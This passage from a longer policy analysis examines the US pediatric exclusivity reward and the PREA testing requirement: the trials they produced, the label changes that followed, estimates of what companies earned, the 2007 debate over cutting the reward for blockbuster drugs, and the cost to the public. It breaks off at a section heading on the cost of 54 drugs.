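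Deferring pediatric studies until after approval lets adults get a useful drug sooner, but it weakens the FDA's position. Before approval, the agency can refuse an application that lacks the pediatric work. After approval, it can publish a letter naming the company and treat the drug as misbranded, but it cannot withdraw the approval over missing pediatric studies. Thaul explains that Congress ruled out withdrawal to protect adults who depended on the drug. Congress did not authorize fines until 2026.

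Drugs for rare diseases, called orphan drugs, are generally exempt from the duty to test. The exemption applies to a particular use rather than the whole drug, so a company that seeks approval for one rare disease and one common disease must still do pediatric studies for the common one. If a drug gets orphan status after approval, the company must still do any studies the FDA has already required. European regulators do not exempt orphan drugs.

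The exemption was a particular problem in cancer, because a drug for an adult tumor may act on a molecule that also drives a different tumor in children. If the adult disease was rare or never occurred in children, the company did not have to study the drug in children. For applications submitted since August 2020, companies have had to study new cancer drugs that act on such molecules in children, even if the drugs have orphan status. The FDA's *Advancing Medicines for Children* (2025) counted 73 studies planned under this change over five years, 59 of which would previously have qualified for an exemption or a waiver.

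Ordinary generics are also exempt. Karst (2026), in *The Dark Side of PREA*, suggests that a company could exploit this by getting its own brand-name drug approved again as a generic and then giving up the original approval, along with the studies it required. Karst knows of no company that has done this.

### Drugs already on the market

None of the five triggers applies if a company keeps selling an existing drug unchanged, but PREA gives the FDA a separate, narrower power to order studies of such drugs. In 2003 the conditions for using it were close to those in the old rule, including the requirement that missing pediatric information could pose significant risks. Congress relaxed them in 2007. The FDA can now order studies if a substantial number of children use the drug for its labeled purposes and better labeling could benefit them.

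The procedure was a bigger obstacle. Under the 2003 law, the FDA could order a company to do a study only after the company had declined the agency's written request and the government had then stated whether its own funding programs could pay for the study. Congress had stopped short of Public Citizen's proposal by requiring the FDA to offer the reward first.

By 2011, the FDA had not ordered any study that a company had declined to do and the foundation had failed to fund. The possibility of an order may have persuaded some companies to accept requests, but there is no direct evidence of that. At least in these years, companies did pediatric studies of drugs already on sale mostly to get the reward.

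### How the reward and the duty fit together

| | Reward (pediatric exclusivity) | Duty (PREA) |
|---|---|---|
| Are the studies compulsory? | No | Yes, unless the FDA waives them |
| What does the company get? | Six more months of protection | Nothing |
| Which uses can the studies cover? | Any use that may benefit children, including uses never approved for adults | Only the use the company is claiming, normally the adult one |
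| Orphan drugs | Eligible | Exempt, apart from certain cancer drugs |
| Old drugs with no protection left | No practical incentive, but public funding is possible | Only if the company seeks one of the five changes or the FDA uses its power over marketed drugs |
| Biological products | Eligible since 2010 | Covered since 2003 |

The duty to test applies even to drugs that sell too little for the exclusivity reward to matter. The FDA estimated in 1998 that, for about a third of the drugs it examined, six more months of exclusivity would not have covered the cost of the necessary studies. PREA does not exempt drugs for low sales, although a drug that very few children would use may qualify for a waiver.

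The reward can produce studies of diseases that the adult label does not mention. The maker of Actonel, an osteoporosis drug for adults, earned the six months by studying it in children with osteogenesis imperfecta, an inherited disease that makes bones break easily. Under PREA, the FDA could not have used an application to treat osteoporosis to require that study. The agency can also offer the reward for orphan drugs, but it usually cannot compel studies of them. Neither law does much for an old drug whose maker plans no changes, which is why the public fund was needed.

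One study can satisfy both laws if the FDA issues its written request before the company submits the results. The company can then receive six months of protection for work it was legally required to do. Thaul's list of recurring questions for Congress includes why the law should offer an incentive for studies that the FDA has the authority to require.

The best argument for offering the reward alongside PREA is that a written request can ask for more than PREA does, such as studies of a second disease or another age group, and that the reward gives companies a financial reason to finish on time. This justifies paying for the additional work, but not for a request that only repeats what PREA requires. The FDA takes the same view in its 2023 draft. Companies may still count required studies toward the reward, but the agency does not expect to issue written requests that contain nothing else.

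## 1998 to 2012: what the trials found, and which drugs were tested

Between 1998 and 2012, companies finished the studies that the FDA had requested for 189 drugs and earned six months of extra protection on each. *Impact of pediatric exclusivity on drug labeling and demonstrations of efficacy* (Wharton and colleagues, 2014) reports that the FDA added pediatric information to the labels of 173 of them. The FDA approved a new use in children or widened an existing one for 108 drugs. For 78, about four in ten, the trials did not establish that the drug worked in children. The other three had no trial that tested whether they worked in children.

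Doctors could already prescribe most of those 78 drugs to children off-label, but before the trials they had no reliable way to tell the 78 from the 108.

The requirement to test led to more label changes than the reward did. The Institute of Medicine's *Outcomes of Written Requests, Requirements, Studies, and Labeling Changes* (2012) gives a total of 425 pediatric label changes from July 1998 to October 2011. The FDA credited 35 percent of them to the reward alone, 54 percent to the requirement and 11 percent to both. About one in ten changes relied on existing data rather than a new pediatric study. The FDA later put the total at 1,000.

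### What doctors learned

FDA staff reviewed the 108 drugs that had gained new labels through pediatric exclusivity by October 2005. Some labels changed in more than one way. The changes extended an approved use to more age groups for 77 drugs, added safety information for 34, and added information on dosing or on how children's bodies handle the drug for 23. Nineteen labels gained a finding that the drug had not been effective, and 12 described a new form, such as a liquid.

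An earlier FDA study, which Pink Sheet's *Pediatric Exclusivity* reported in August 2003, found that 36 percent of the pediatric studies produced significant new dosing or safety information. The others still had some value because they let doctors who had guessed the right dose be sure of it.

The audit office for which Heinrich testified in 2001, by now renamed the Government Accountability Office (GAO), reviewed the program again in 2007. Its examples include these:

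| Drug | Condition | What the new label told doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Oxcarbazepine | Partial seizures | Children aged 2 to 4 who weigh under 44 pounds need twice the adult dose per pound |
| Methylphenidate (Ritalin) | Attention deficit disorder | Teenagers clear the drug faster and may need more of it |
| Ondansetron | Nausea after surgery | Doses for babies from 1 month old; the label had previously started at age 2 |
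| Budesonide | Asthma | The drug can slow growth |
| Sumatriptan | Migraine | Five studies did not establish that it was safe and effective, and some children had suffered strokes or lost vision |
| Irinotecan | Tumors | Children's disease progressed faster and they died sooner |

A doctor who scaled down the adult dose of oxcarbazepine by weight would have given a small child half the dose the child needed, and might have concluded that the drug did not work. Other trials found dangers in routine hospital practice. Duke Health's *Study Finds Safety Test Results on Children's Drugs Not Always Reaching Physicians* describes a trial in which more children died when doctors sedated them with propofol, a common anesthetic, than when they used standard sedatives.

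New labels still came slowly. For 45 drugs that earned the reward between 2002 and 2005, the FDA took almost nine months on average to approve the new wording after the company first submitted its results, hardly faster than in 2001. The slowest approval took 1,055 days. In the slow cases, the FDA had asked for more analysis or more trials, and companies sometimes took a year to respond. The FDA never used the dispute procedure Congress created in 2002, but its officials told auditors for GAO's 2007 report that reminding a company of the procedure helped to settle the wording.

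### Drugs that failed and trials that failed

Only 19 of the 108 labels that FDA staff reviewed included a finding that the drug had not been effective, a smaller share than the 78 out of 189 that Wharton and colleagues counted. Part of the difference probably comes from the later drugs, which were less likely to succeed. But the FDA had also traditionally left negative results off labels. By October 2011 it had granted the reward for 14 active moieties without adding anything from the studies to the label. In some of these cases, the agency reasoned that the label needed no change because the drug had not worked but had raised no new safety concern. One trial found that the antifungal fluconazole worked no better against scalp ringworm than an older treatment. Years later, according to the Institute of Medicine, the label still did not mention the trial.

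This defeated much of the purpose of paying for negative results. In 2007 Congress required labels to include the results of every study done under either law, favorable or not, and told the FDA to publish its reviews of the data. GAO's *Pediatric Research* (2011) found that all 130 products with studies completed since then had new pediatric labeling. The Institute of Medicine, using a different FDA list, found two products that had earned the reward after the law changed but had no new label.

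Even a complete label could be hard to interpret. Many negative results appeared under the old disclaimer that safety and effectiveness "have not been established" in children, which was also used for drugs untested in children. A doctor had to read further to find out whether a pediatric trial had been done.

Some of the 78 drugs may still work, since a trial can miss a real benefit if it uses the wrong dose or too few children. Benjamin, a pediatrician at Duke University, and colleagues compared successful and failed trials of blood pressure drugs in children. The successful trials used forms of the drug made for children and tested widely spaced doses, while the failed ones tested doses so close together that they overlapped. In a trial of the asthma drug fluticasone in very young children, some patients assigned to placebo had the drug in their blood and some assigned to the drug had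 none. The FDA's reviewer judged that the study could not support any conclusion.

The reward did little to prevent such failures. A company earned the same six months for a weak trial as for a strong one if both met the written request, so the FDA had to specify a good design in advance. Vitiello (2008), in *Recent developments and strategies in pediatric pharmacology research in the USA*, writes that the deadline may also have pushed companies to put speed ahead of quality. The FDA learned from some of the failures and called for stronger designs in its later requests for blood pressure trials. The Institute of Medicine judged that requests had generally improved.

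### The antidepressant warning

Doctors had prescribed the newer antidepressants to depressed children for years on little evidence. Most were selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors (SSRIs), such as Prozac. Drug companies had taken so little interest before 1997 that a public grant paid for the first trial showing that Prozac helped depressed children. Raz (2005), in *Perspectives on the Efficacy of Antidepressants for Child and Adolescent Depression*, notes that professional guidelines recommended SSRIs as the first choice for these children before most of the rigorous trials had begun.

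Over the next ten years, companies paid for most of the placebo-controlled trials of antidepressants in children. Vitiello attributes this to the reward but does not say how many trials companies ran specifically to earn it.

In January 2003 the FDA approved Prozac for children. Within about five months psychiatrists were asking whether the drug was linked to suicidal thinking in young patients. That December the British drug regulator supported Prozac for children but concluded that the risks of three other SSRIs (sertraline, citalopram and escitalopram) outweighed their benefits. It could not judge a fourth, fluvoxamine. The FDA issued a first warning in March 2004. By September it had reviewed 24 trials of nine antidepressants in children with depression, obsessive-compulsive disorder and other psychiatric conditions.

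In October 2004 the FDA ordered companies to put a boxed warning, its most prominent kind, on all antidepressants. According to the warning, about 4 percent of young patients on the drugs in trials had suicidal thoughts or behavior, compared with 2 percent on placebo. Nobody in the trials died by suicide.

No trial of ordinary size could have shown this difference. With 100 children on the drug and 100 on a placebo, those rates would produce about four cases against two, which could easily be chance. The FDA could detect the difference because it could pool the results of many trials by competing companies. To earn the six months of exclusivity, a company had to give the agency its full results, whether or not it published them.

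The unpublished results also changed estimates of how well the drugs worked. Raz describes a review that combined five published papers with six unpublished studies obtained through the British regulator. It found solid evidence of a benefit only for Prozac. A later, more favorable review found that better-run trials tended to have better results, and concluded that most of the newer antidepressants probably worked. The evidence was strongest for Prozac. In one large publicly funded trial, 61 percent of depressed teenagers improved on it, against 35 percent on placebo.

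The FDA was therefore rewarding companies for evidence that damaged their products, but companies could still profit. According to Vitiello, the maker of one widely prescribed antidepressant spent $35 million on pediatric studies and gained $242 million from the extra months of exclusivity. Most of the drug's sales were presumably to adults, so a bad result in children threatened only a small part of them. Refusing to run trials would not have protected a company from the warning, since the FDA applied it to every antidepressant.

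But the reward could produce such evidence only when companies accepted it. The maker of bupropion, another antidepressant, declined a request to test the drug in depressed children. The NIH estimated that the study would cost $7.4 million, and by the end of 2005 nobody had funded it.

### Which drugs companies tested

Critics argued that the reward directed research toward drugs that sold well to adults instead of the drugs children most needed. Vitiello cites an analysis that found the studies matched adult drug use more closely than children's needs.

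The way requests began partly supports the charge. Companies proposed about 80 percent of the studies that the FDA requested, and the FDA initiated the rest. Nobody else had an organized way to suggest a study. But between 2002 and 2005 the agency turned away 51 of 134 proposals, at least at first, and it often changed the others. Neither Congress nor the FDA had set out how to judge the expected benefit to children, however, and written requests rarely explained it. The Institute of Medicine was unimpressed by repeated requests to study similar drugs, especially after the first ones had failed. It was also troubled that a company could earn as much from a small dosing study as from a large trial.

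FDA's *Pediatric Exclusivity Granted* (2016), a list of the drugs that earned the reward, shows the influence of the adult market. It includes alfuzosin, which older men take for an enlarged prostate. Its maker tested it in children with bladder problems caused by conditions such as spina bifida. Merck, like the maker of Actonel before it, tested its osteoporosis drug, alendronate, in children with brittle-bone disease. Adult sales paid for both studies, but the children in them had serious conditions that few companies would have studied for the pediatric market alone.

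The list also includes ammonium lactate, a skin treatment, alongside the blood pressure drug amlodipine, one of the best-selling drugs in the world at the time. In 2001, 53.5 percent of the marketed drugs with written requests sold less than $120 million a year. That figure covers requests rather than finished trials, and companies might have turned down the requests for their lower-selling drugs. A rough calculation suggests that many of the requests they accepted were still for such drugs. Companies declined 41 of the 214 requests that the FDA issued between 2002 and 2005 for drugs with protection left. If the same 53.5 percent of those requests were for drugs with sales below $120 million, there were about 114 of them. Even if all 41 refusals came from that group, the remaining 73 would make up 42 percent of the requests that companies accepted.

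Wharton and colleagues found that a drug's sales did not predict whether its trials would show it worked. This finding is sometimes relevant to suspicions that the trials were biased, but it does not show which drugs companies chose to test.

The drugs tested only partly matched children's illnesses. GAO's 2007 report found that the reward had led to studies of four or five of the ten drugs that doctors prescribed most often to children, depending on the survey. Cancer, the leading cause of death by disease among American children aged 1 to 14, was the largest category, with 28 of the drugs under study. Neurological and psychiatric disorders followed with 26. About 12 percent of the drugs that earned the reward in those years had been tested in rare diseases.

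Companies were least willing to study drugs for some of the most common childhood illnesses. They declined 19 percent of requests overall, but 36 percent of those for lung drugs and 41 percent of those for drugs against bacterial and other nonviral infections. Lung drugs include treatments for asthma, the most common chronic illness in American children.

Adult sales clearly influenced which drugs were tested, but the reward was large enough to make trials worthwhile for many drugs that were far from best-sellers. The stronger criticism is that the program left out drugs that had no protection left to extend and drugs whose makers declined to test them.

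### What happened when companies declined

Companies accepted 173 of the 214 requests issued from 2002 to 2005, or 81 percent. The FDA had first sent 146 of the 214 under the 1997 law and reissued them because companies had not replied or finished the work. By the end of 2005, companies had completed the studies for 59 of the accepted requests, and the other 114 were still in progress. The FDA granted the six months of exclusivity in 52 of the 55 cases it had decided.

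After 2008 the acceptance rate rose to almost 90 percent. This is less impressive than it looks, because companies usually agree to do studies they have proposed. They probably refused mainly the studies that the FDA had proposed.

When a company declined a request, the FDA had to decide whether children still needed the information. It dropped 32 of the 41 declined requests, for reasons that included the arrival of a safer drug, the end of the patent, very little use in children, and studies that someone else was already running. It referred the other nine for funding to the Foundation for the NIH, which had not funded any of them by the end of 2005.

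The foundation did not have enough money for the nine studies. The NIH had cost estimates for six of them, which came to at least $43 million, while the foundation was raising about $1 million a year for this work. In April 2006 the foundation committed all $4.13 million it had raised to studying one drug, baclofen, which relaxes stiff muscles in children with cerebral palsy. That covered about half the cost, and the NIH agreed to pay the rest.

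In 2011 GAO reported that few drugs had been studied through these arrangements after a company declined to study them. For drugs with no protection left, companies had accepted only one request before 2006 and accepted none in the next five years. The NIH funded some of these studies instead, and by the end of 2011 researchers had sent the FDA results from at least five.

### Whether the results reached doctors

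Doctors often do not read labels and rely instead on journals, reference books and other summaries, so it mattered whether the trials were published. In 2006 Benjamin and colleagues, some of them FDA staff, searched peer-reviewed journals for 253 studies that companies conducted for the reward between 1998 and 2004. According to Duke Health, they found fewer than half.

Journals had published 54 percent of the studies that led to a positive label change, such as adding a finding that the drug was safe and effective in children, but only 36 percent of those that led to a negative one. The researchers also identified 100 studies with an important finding on dose, safety or effectiveness that differed from what doctors knew about adults, and journals had published only 37 of them.

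Benjamin and colleagues found the same pattern in a later study. Fox News' *Safety data from kid drug trials often unpublished* reported that when trials with important new safety findings appeared in journals, half of the articles focused on something else. Companies own the data and have an obvious reason to prefer favorable results, but journal editors may also be less interested in drugs that had no effect. A doctor who followed the literature closely would still have got too favorable an impression of these drugs. From 2007, the requirement to post FDA reviews made the missing results available to anyone who knew where to look.

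Labels affected what doctors prescribed, according to Yin and Olson's *New Clinical Information and Physician Prescribing* (2018). They studied drugs approved between 1990 and 2007, using a national survey of visits to doctors' offices. A type of drug can gain or lose popularity for many reasons besides its label, so they compared the change in children's prescriptions with the change in adults' prescriptions for similar drugs whose labels had stayed the same. This method, called difference-in-differences, attributes the gap between the two trends to the new label. They also accounted for journal articles and drug company promotion, which could have spread the same information.

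Most of the label changes led doctors to prescribe the drug to fewer children. The drop was largest when the label said the drug did not work in children, but prescriptions also fell when it disclosed a new risk. The estimates assume that prescriptions for children and adults would otherwise have moved together. If people had become more worried about medicating children in general, for example, the labels would look more influential than they were. But that worry would not easily explain why the drop was largest for drugs that had failed their trials.

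Yin and Olson interpret the decline as a reduction in wasteful off-label prescribing. That interpretation is reasonable for a drug that does not work, but less certain for one with a new warning, because some children may have gone without a treatment that would have helped them.

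## 2007 to 2012: how much companies earned from the reward

When Congress renewed the reward in 2002, both sides of the windfall dispute still had to guess what pediatric trials cost. In February 2007, eight months before the reward was due to expire again, Li and colleagues at Duke University and the FDA published better figures. They estimated costs and gains for nine drugs, using the trial reports that companies had sent the agency. In the median case, the extra six months earned the company $134.3 million more than it had spent on the trials. The results ranged from a loss on one drug to a gain of more than half a billion dollars on another.

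### Estimating the costs and the gains

Between 2002 and 2004, companies submitted pediatric data on 59 drugs, from 137 trials with almost 23,000 children. The team sorted the drugs into nine groups, mostly by area of medicine, and picked one from each, choosing the most recent application with the most complete records. Companies had run 27 trials of these nine drugs, including 16 that tested whether the drug worked.

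Companies rarely publish what a trial costs, so the team estimated the cost of each one from its final report. It entered details such as the number of patients, hospitals and medical procedures into commercial databases based on more than 240,000 agreements between companies and the doctors who run their trials. It priced the central lab tests with a laboratory company's pricing tool. The team used the higher of the two estimates this method gave for each trial, because the databases were mostly used for adult trials and its members knew from experience that trials in children cost more per patient. Companies confirmed the estimates on condition that the article did not identify them or their products, so it lists the drugs only by number and disease.

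The trials for each written request cost a median of $12.34 million in total, with a range of $5.1 million to $43.8 million. (The article's trial-by-trial figures give a median of about $14.2 million, but the difference hardly affects the results.) The 2001 Tufts survey had reported an average of $3.87 million. An effectiveness trial cost a median of $6.5 million, near the top of the range the NIH had given, while a single-dose study of how children's bodies handle the drug cost about $900,000.

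To estimate the gain, the team took each drug's average annual sales over three years and subtracted 10 percent for discounts to insurers. It assumed the company kept half of the rest after paying to make, market and distribute the drug. This was more than the industry average of 45 percent because companies spend less on marketing a drug near the end of its patent. The team then deducted 30 percent for tax. Because a company pays for the trials years before it collects the reward, the team reduced future income by 8 percent for each year of waiting and increased past trial costs at the same rate.

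Dividing the net gain by the cost of the trials gives the net return-to-cost ratio. A ratio of 0 means that the company broke even, and a ratio of 1 means that it got its money back and the same amount again. The calculation for the most and the least profitable of the nine drugs went as follows:

| Step | Acid reflux drug | Antibiotic |
|---|---|---|
| Annual sales after discounts | $3,811 million | $28.3 million |
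| After 30 percent tax | $2,668 million | $19.8 million |
| Half of that, kept as margin | $1,334 million | $9.9 million |
| Discounted at 8 percent a year | $1,030 million (3.36 years) | $8.6 million (1.89 years) |
| Half of that, for six months | $514.8 million | $4.3 million |
| Cost of trials after tax | $6.9 million | $13.2 million |
| Net gain or loss | $507.9 million | −$8.9 million |
| Net return-to-cost ratio | 73.63 | −0.68 |

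Taking off tax before costs looks odd, but the order makes no difference to the result.

The maker of the reflux drug earned its $508 million by running three trials with 216 patients aged 12 to 17. The maker of the antibiotic ran four trials with 614 children and lost $8.9 million. To break even, the antibiotic would have needed annual sales of about $87 million, three times its actual sales.

The table lists the full results from the highest ratio to the lowest, along with the team's estimates for a reward of only three months. The totals in the last row come from adding up the figures for the nine drugs.

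| Condition studied | Trials | Cost after tax | Gain from six months, after tax | Ratio, six months | Ratio, three months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acid reflux | 3 | $6.9 million | $514.8 million | 73.63 | 36.31 |
| Tumors | 1 | $3.7 million | $122.8 million | 32.25 | 15.62 |
| Brittle-bone disease | 2 | $7.7 million | $215.5 million | 26.85 | 12.93 |
| Type 2 diabetes | 1 | $6.2 million | $140.4 million | 21.72 | 10.36 |
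| Asthma and allergy | 2 | $14.3 million | $192.5 million | 12.44 | 5.72 |
| Depression and anxiety | 8 | $34.7 million | $277.2 million | 6.98 | 2.99 |
| High blood pressure | 2 | $10.4 million | $51.3 million | 3.95 | 1.48 |
| Attention deficit disorder | 4 | $30.1 million | $99.7 million | 2.31 | 0.65 |
| Bacterial infection | 4 | $13.2 million | $4.3 million | −0.68 | −0.84 |
| All nine | 27 | $127 million | $1.62 billion | 11.7 | 5.4 |

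For every dollar they spent on trials, the companies as a group got back that dollar and almost $12 more. The reflux drug alone brought in nearly a third of the money. The figures for the depression drug match those for the antidepressant in Vitiello's example.

A company's earnings had little to do with how much doctors learned from its trials. The antibiotic trials led the FDA to approve the drug for babies from 3 months old and to advise against using it for meningitis. The tumor drug had only one trial, and its label kept the old disclaimer about safety and effectiveness, yet its maker's net gain was 32 times the cost.

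### How far to trust the figures

Five of the nine drugs had annual sales above $1 billion, compared with 13 of the full 59. The sample therefore makes the program look more lucrative than it was, as Li and colleagues acknowledged. They thought that most of the 59 had earned a much lower return and that several might have come close to breaking even.

The article gives $181 million as the median annual sales of the 59 drugs, but one of its tables shows only 18 with sales below $200 million. The two figures conflict, so the true median may be somewhat higher. By the team's method, a drug with sales of $181 million would gain about $28.5 million after tax from six more months of protection, if its existing protection were about to run out. After subtracting the sample's median after-tax cost of $10.4 million, the net gain is about 1.75 times the cost, or about 1.2 times after a three-year wait,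 which is attractive but hardly a windfall. Gorman (2007), in *Testimony before the Senate Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee*, gave a similar figure of 1.5 on behalf of the American Academy of Pediatrics.

The team also had no figures for the costs of developing a liquid or chewable form, running studies in young animals, or filing the results with the FDA, so it left these out. It didn't count the risk that a pediatric trial would reveal a side effect that reduced sales to adults. Companies had finished the trials and submitted the results for all 59 drugs, so the sample contains no drug whose maker spent money on trials and gave up.

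Other errors probably make the estimates of companies' net earnings too low. The team used its high cost estimates throughout. A drug whose sales were still growing would have earned more in its last six months than its three-year average suggests, and a company could also gain from advertising a newly approved use in children. Some companies may have paid less than the usual price for their trials. *Pediatric Exclusivity Revenues for Cancer Drugs* notes that makers of some cancer drugs contracted with the Children's Oncology Group, a nonprofit trial network that the National Cancer Institute supports.

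The most serious problem is that the method credits the reward with everything a company sold in the extra six months. Without the reward, some patients would have stayed with the original drug even after generics arrived. When the FDA valued the reward in 2001, it counted only the 70 percent of sales that it expected generics to take. Patients also take time to switch, so the share lost in the first six months could be lower than 70 percent.

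If it is 55 percent, a figure chosen for illustration and not taken from Li and colleagues, the reflux drug's gain falls to $283 million and its ratio to about 40. The ratio for the nine drugs together would drop from 11.7 to about 6. The drug with sales of $181 million would have a ratio of about 0.5, or less if its maker has to wait for the money. Blockbusters would still earn far more than their trials cost, while the median drug would do only a little better than break even.

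### The attempt to shorten the reward for blockbusters

Li and colleagues concluded that the program overpaid the makers of blockbusters, but they warned against cutting the reward to three months for every drug. They said companies might then stop testing drugs with thin margins, such as treatments for bacterial infections and high blood pressure.

The examples are not especially convincing. The antibiotic lost money even with a six-month reward, so its maker can't have decided to test it because of the reward's length. The blood pressure drug would still have had a ratio of 1.48 with three months. According to the article, a shorter reward would have little effect on drugs that many children already took, such as the one for attention deficit disorder, but that drug had the smallest margin of the eight that made money. With a three-month reward, it would have lost about $2.7 million if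 only 55 percent of sales count.

A stronger objection to a uniform cut is that the median drug would earn little or nothing beyond the cost of the trials. Three months of exclusivity would bring in about $14 million after tax for a drug with sales of $181 million, or about $8 million on the 55 percent assumption, while typical trials cost $10.4 million. Many companies with drugs of that size would have had no financial reason to accept a written request.

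Gorman told senators that the Academy insisted that any change be simple to administer and not reduce the number of drugs that companies studied in children. In 2001 the Academy had suggested varying the reward according to how badly doctors needed the information. Now it opposed complicated formulas, because every additional factor the FDA had to weigh would give companies something to dispute or litigate. It also opposed cutting the reward for all drugs, but would accept a simple reduction for blockbusters alone.

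A Senate committee wrote a reduction of that kind into its bill. A Senate briefing paper, *S. 1082* (2007), explains that a drug would earn only three months of exclusivity if its annual US sales exceeded $1 billion when the FDA issued the written request. Senator Allard proposed keeping six months for every drug, but the committee rejected his proposal by 11 votes to 10. The full Senate passed the bill, including the shorter reward for blockbusters, on May 9, 2007.

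Li and colleagues studied nine drugs, five of them blockbusters. If those five had already been selling that well when the FDA issued its requests, the cut would have applied to them and removed about $670 million of the $1.62 billion total. All five would have remained very profitable. The depression drug, which had the most expensive trials, would still have earned its maker almost $3 net for every dollar spent.

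The Senate's version had weaknesses. A drug with sales just under the limit would have kept a reward worth about $220 million before tax, while one just over it would have received about half as much. More seriously, the bill based the reward on sales at the date of the request, which could be years before the extra months began. According to Reilly (2007), who testified for the industry association PhRMA, 20 percent of written requests concerned drugs still in development. Those drugs had no sales yet, so they would have earned the full six months however well they sold later. Measuring sales in the last years of protection would have fixed this problem, but companies would have had to start trials without knowing how long the reward would be.

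The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of bills, expected the renewal to add $150 million to federal direct spending over ten years, but only $5 million in the first five. A company that accepted a request in 2008 might not receive its six months of exclusivity until well into the next decade, so the cost of renewal looked small to the Congress voting on it.

The House passed its own bill on July 11. The bill kept six months of exclusivity for every drug, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Legislation in the 110th Congress* (2007). The final law adopted this House provision and renewed the program until October 2012.

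### The industry's case for keeping six months

Reilly argued against both a shorter reward for all drugs and a lower tier for some. Companies run pediatric trials at their own risk, because they can fail to recruit enough patients, miss the deadline or fall short of the written request. A rival product might also take much of the drug's market before the six extra months begin.

Those risks are real, but they do not justify the full six-month reward for blockbusters. The FDA rarely refused the reward once a company had submitted its studies. Even if far more programs had failed before reaching the FDA, a three-month reward would have been enough for a blockbuster. The maker of the depression drug, for example, would have broken even on average with only a one-in-four chance of earning it.

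Reilly also pointed to rising costs. The Tufts center had found that the average cost of answering a written request grew eightfold between 2000 and 2006, as the average number of patients per request rose by 178 percent and the number of studies by 60 percent. Eight times the center's earlier average is about $31 million. That would be a large expense for a drug that sells $181 million a year, which is a good argument against cutting the reward for everyone. But for a drug that sells $1 billion a year, three months of exclusivity would bring in about $112 million before tax by the method of Li and colleagues, or $62 million if only 55 percent of the sales count.

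Reilly also pointed out that only about a tenth of the drugs that had earned the reward were blockbusters, and said their profits helped pay for pediatric studies of other drugs. Since the reward began, companies had hired pediatric specialists and built up departments that had barely existed. This is the industry's most interesting argument, because Li and colleagues counted the cost of individual trials but not of a permanent staff. But a company can spend a blockbuster's profits however it likes, and making money on one drug gives it no reason to run an unprofitable trial of another. If blockbusters were only a tenth of the drugs rewarded, a lower tier for them would also have left the incentive unchanged for the other nine-tenths.

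The research was a better argument for the program. Reilly reported that completed pediatric studies had increased from 58 at the end of 2000 to 568 at the end of 2006. Doctors can keep using the findings after a company's single six-month extension ends, for as long as they prescribe the drug.

The value of that information is harder to measure. Li and colleagues found that the new labels for 20 of the 59 drugs changed the dose, added a safety finding or reported that the drug was not effective in children. They concluded that 34 percent of the time, doctors who prescribed the 59 drugs before 2002 had been getting the dose wrong or exposing a child to risk for little benefit. Reilly repeated this to Congress. But 34 percent is the share of drugs with these label changes, so it doesn't measure how often doctors prescribed wrongly. Doctors may have prescribed some of the drugs far more often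 than others, and a new safety warning does not mean that every earlier prescription was a mistake.

### The $360 billion estimate

In 2012, a group of economists and drug company employees published a much larger estimate of the gross economic benefits, about $360 billion. Eli Lilly, the maker of Prozac, funded the work, and three of the authors were its employees and shareholders.

The $360 billion is the value the authors placed on new research that the reward had encouraged. They treated better prescribing for children as a separate benefit. Any estimate of this kind depends on assumptions about how much extra research companies did because of the reward, how much longer or healthier people's lives became as a result, and the dollar value of those improvements.

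In 2001, the FDA projected that the reward would earn companies about $11.8 billion in extra profit over 20 years. If companies had spent all of that on research, each dollar would have had to produce about $30 in benefits to reach the estimated $360 billion. If they had spent a fifth of it, each dollar would have had to produce about $150. This comparison is rough because the two estimates may cover different periods.

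Some drug research has been that valuable, but the average value of past research is a poor guide to the value of what the added money would fund. Companies presumably fund their most promising projects first, with or without an extra six months of sales, so the added money would go to less promising ones.

The estimate also does not subtract the extra money that patients and insurers paid while they waited for generics. Even if it were correct, it would be an argument for giving drug companies more money in general. If more profit leads to more research and longer lives, Congress could get the same benefit by granting the six months without requiring pediatric trials. Pediatric exclusivity has to be justified by what the trials taught doctors about treating children, and nobody had put a reliable dollar value on that.

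### The end of the renewal debates

The reward came up for renewal again in 2012. When Thaul briefed Congress beforehand, she still relied on Li and colleagues' study of nine drugs to estimate what companies had gained. A study of 54 drugs did not appear until 2018.

The duty to test under PREA was due to expire with the reward, because Congress had tied the two together in 2003. Letting the reward lapse would therefore have ended the compulsory tests too, unless Congress separated the two laws. The House had tried to separate them in 2007, but the final law kept the link.

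Gorman, speaking for the Academy, had asked for PREA to be permanent, since the FDA's power to ensure that drugs are safe for adults has no end date. Gorman wanted Congress to reconsider the reward every five years, because the drug market changes and a payment that was right in one decade might be wrong in the next.

Congress made both permanent in the Food and Drug Administration Safety and Innovation Act of 2012. Companies could then plan trials that take years to run with more certainty, but Congress no longer faced the deadline that had forced it to reconsider the size of the reward in 2001 and 2007. Drugs with very large sales still earn the same six-month extension as any other drug. When the federal government chose ten drugs for price negotiations under Medicare, the public insurance program for older Americans, six had already received the extension, according to the campaign group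 KEI (2023).

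## 2017 to 2025: what the public paid, and cheaper ways to buy the same trials

When Congress made pediatric exclusivity permanent in 2012, it had no recent estimate of what the six months cost patients, insurers and taxpayers. The FDA's projection was 11 years old. Li and colleagues had measured what companies earned, which is a different amount. Later studies came closer to measuring the public's cost, though they often used a company's extra revenue to approximate it.

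### The company's gain and the public's loss

Suppose 100 people need a drug for six months. That supply sells for $100 as the original or $20 as a generic, and either version costs $10 to make. While only the original is on sale, 90 people buy it and 10 cannot afford it. Once generics arrive, 30 people stay with the original and 70 take a generic.

| | Original only | With generics |
|---|---|---|
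| People taking the original at $100 | 90 | 30 |
| People taking a generic at $20 | 0 | 70 |
| People going without | 10 | 0 |
| Total spending | $9,000 | $4,400 |

If the generics come six months late, the company keeps 60 customers it would have lost. Its revenue is $6,000 higher (60 × $100) and its profit is $5,400 higher (60 × $90). It has to pay for the pediatric trials out of that profit.

Patients and insurers pay $80 more for each of those 60 people than a generic would have cost, or $4,800 in total. The company gains more than patients and insurers lose because it also takes the $600 profit that generic manufacturers would have made on the same people.

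The ten people who cannot afford the original get no treatment. If treatment is worth $60 to each of them and a generic costs $10 to make, the delay wastes $50 per person, or $500 in all. Economists call this a deadweight loss because nobody receives the $500, whereas the $4,800 at least goes to a company that ran some trials. The loss is hard to measure because people who never buy a drug do not appear in its sales figures, so the estimates below leave it out.

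Few patients pay the full price of a drug themselves. Thaul pointed out to Congress that government programs and private insurers pay more while exclusivity delays generics, though they may save money later if better labels prevent useless or unsafe prescriptions.

### What 54 drugs cost

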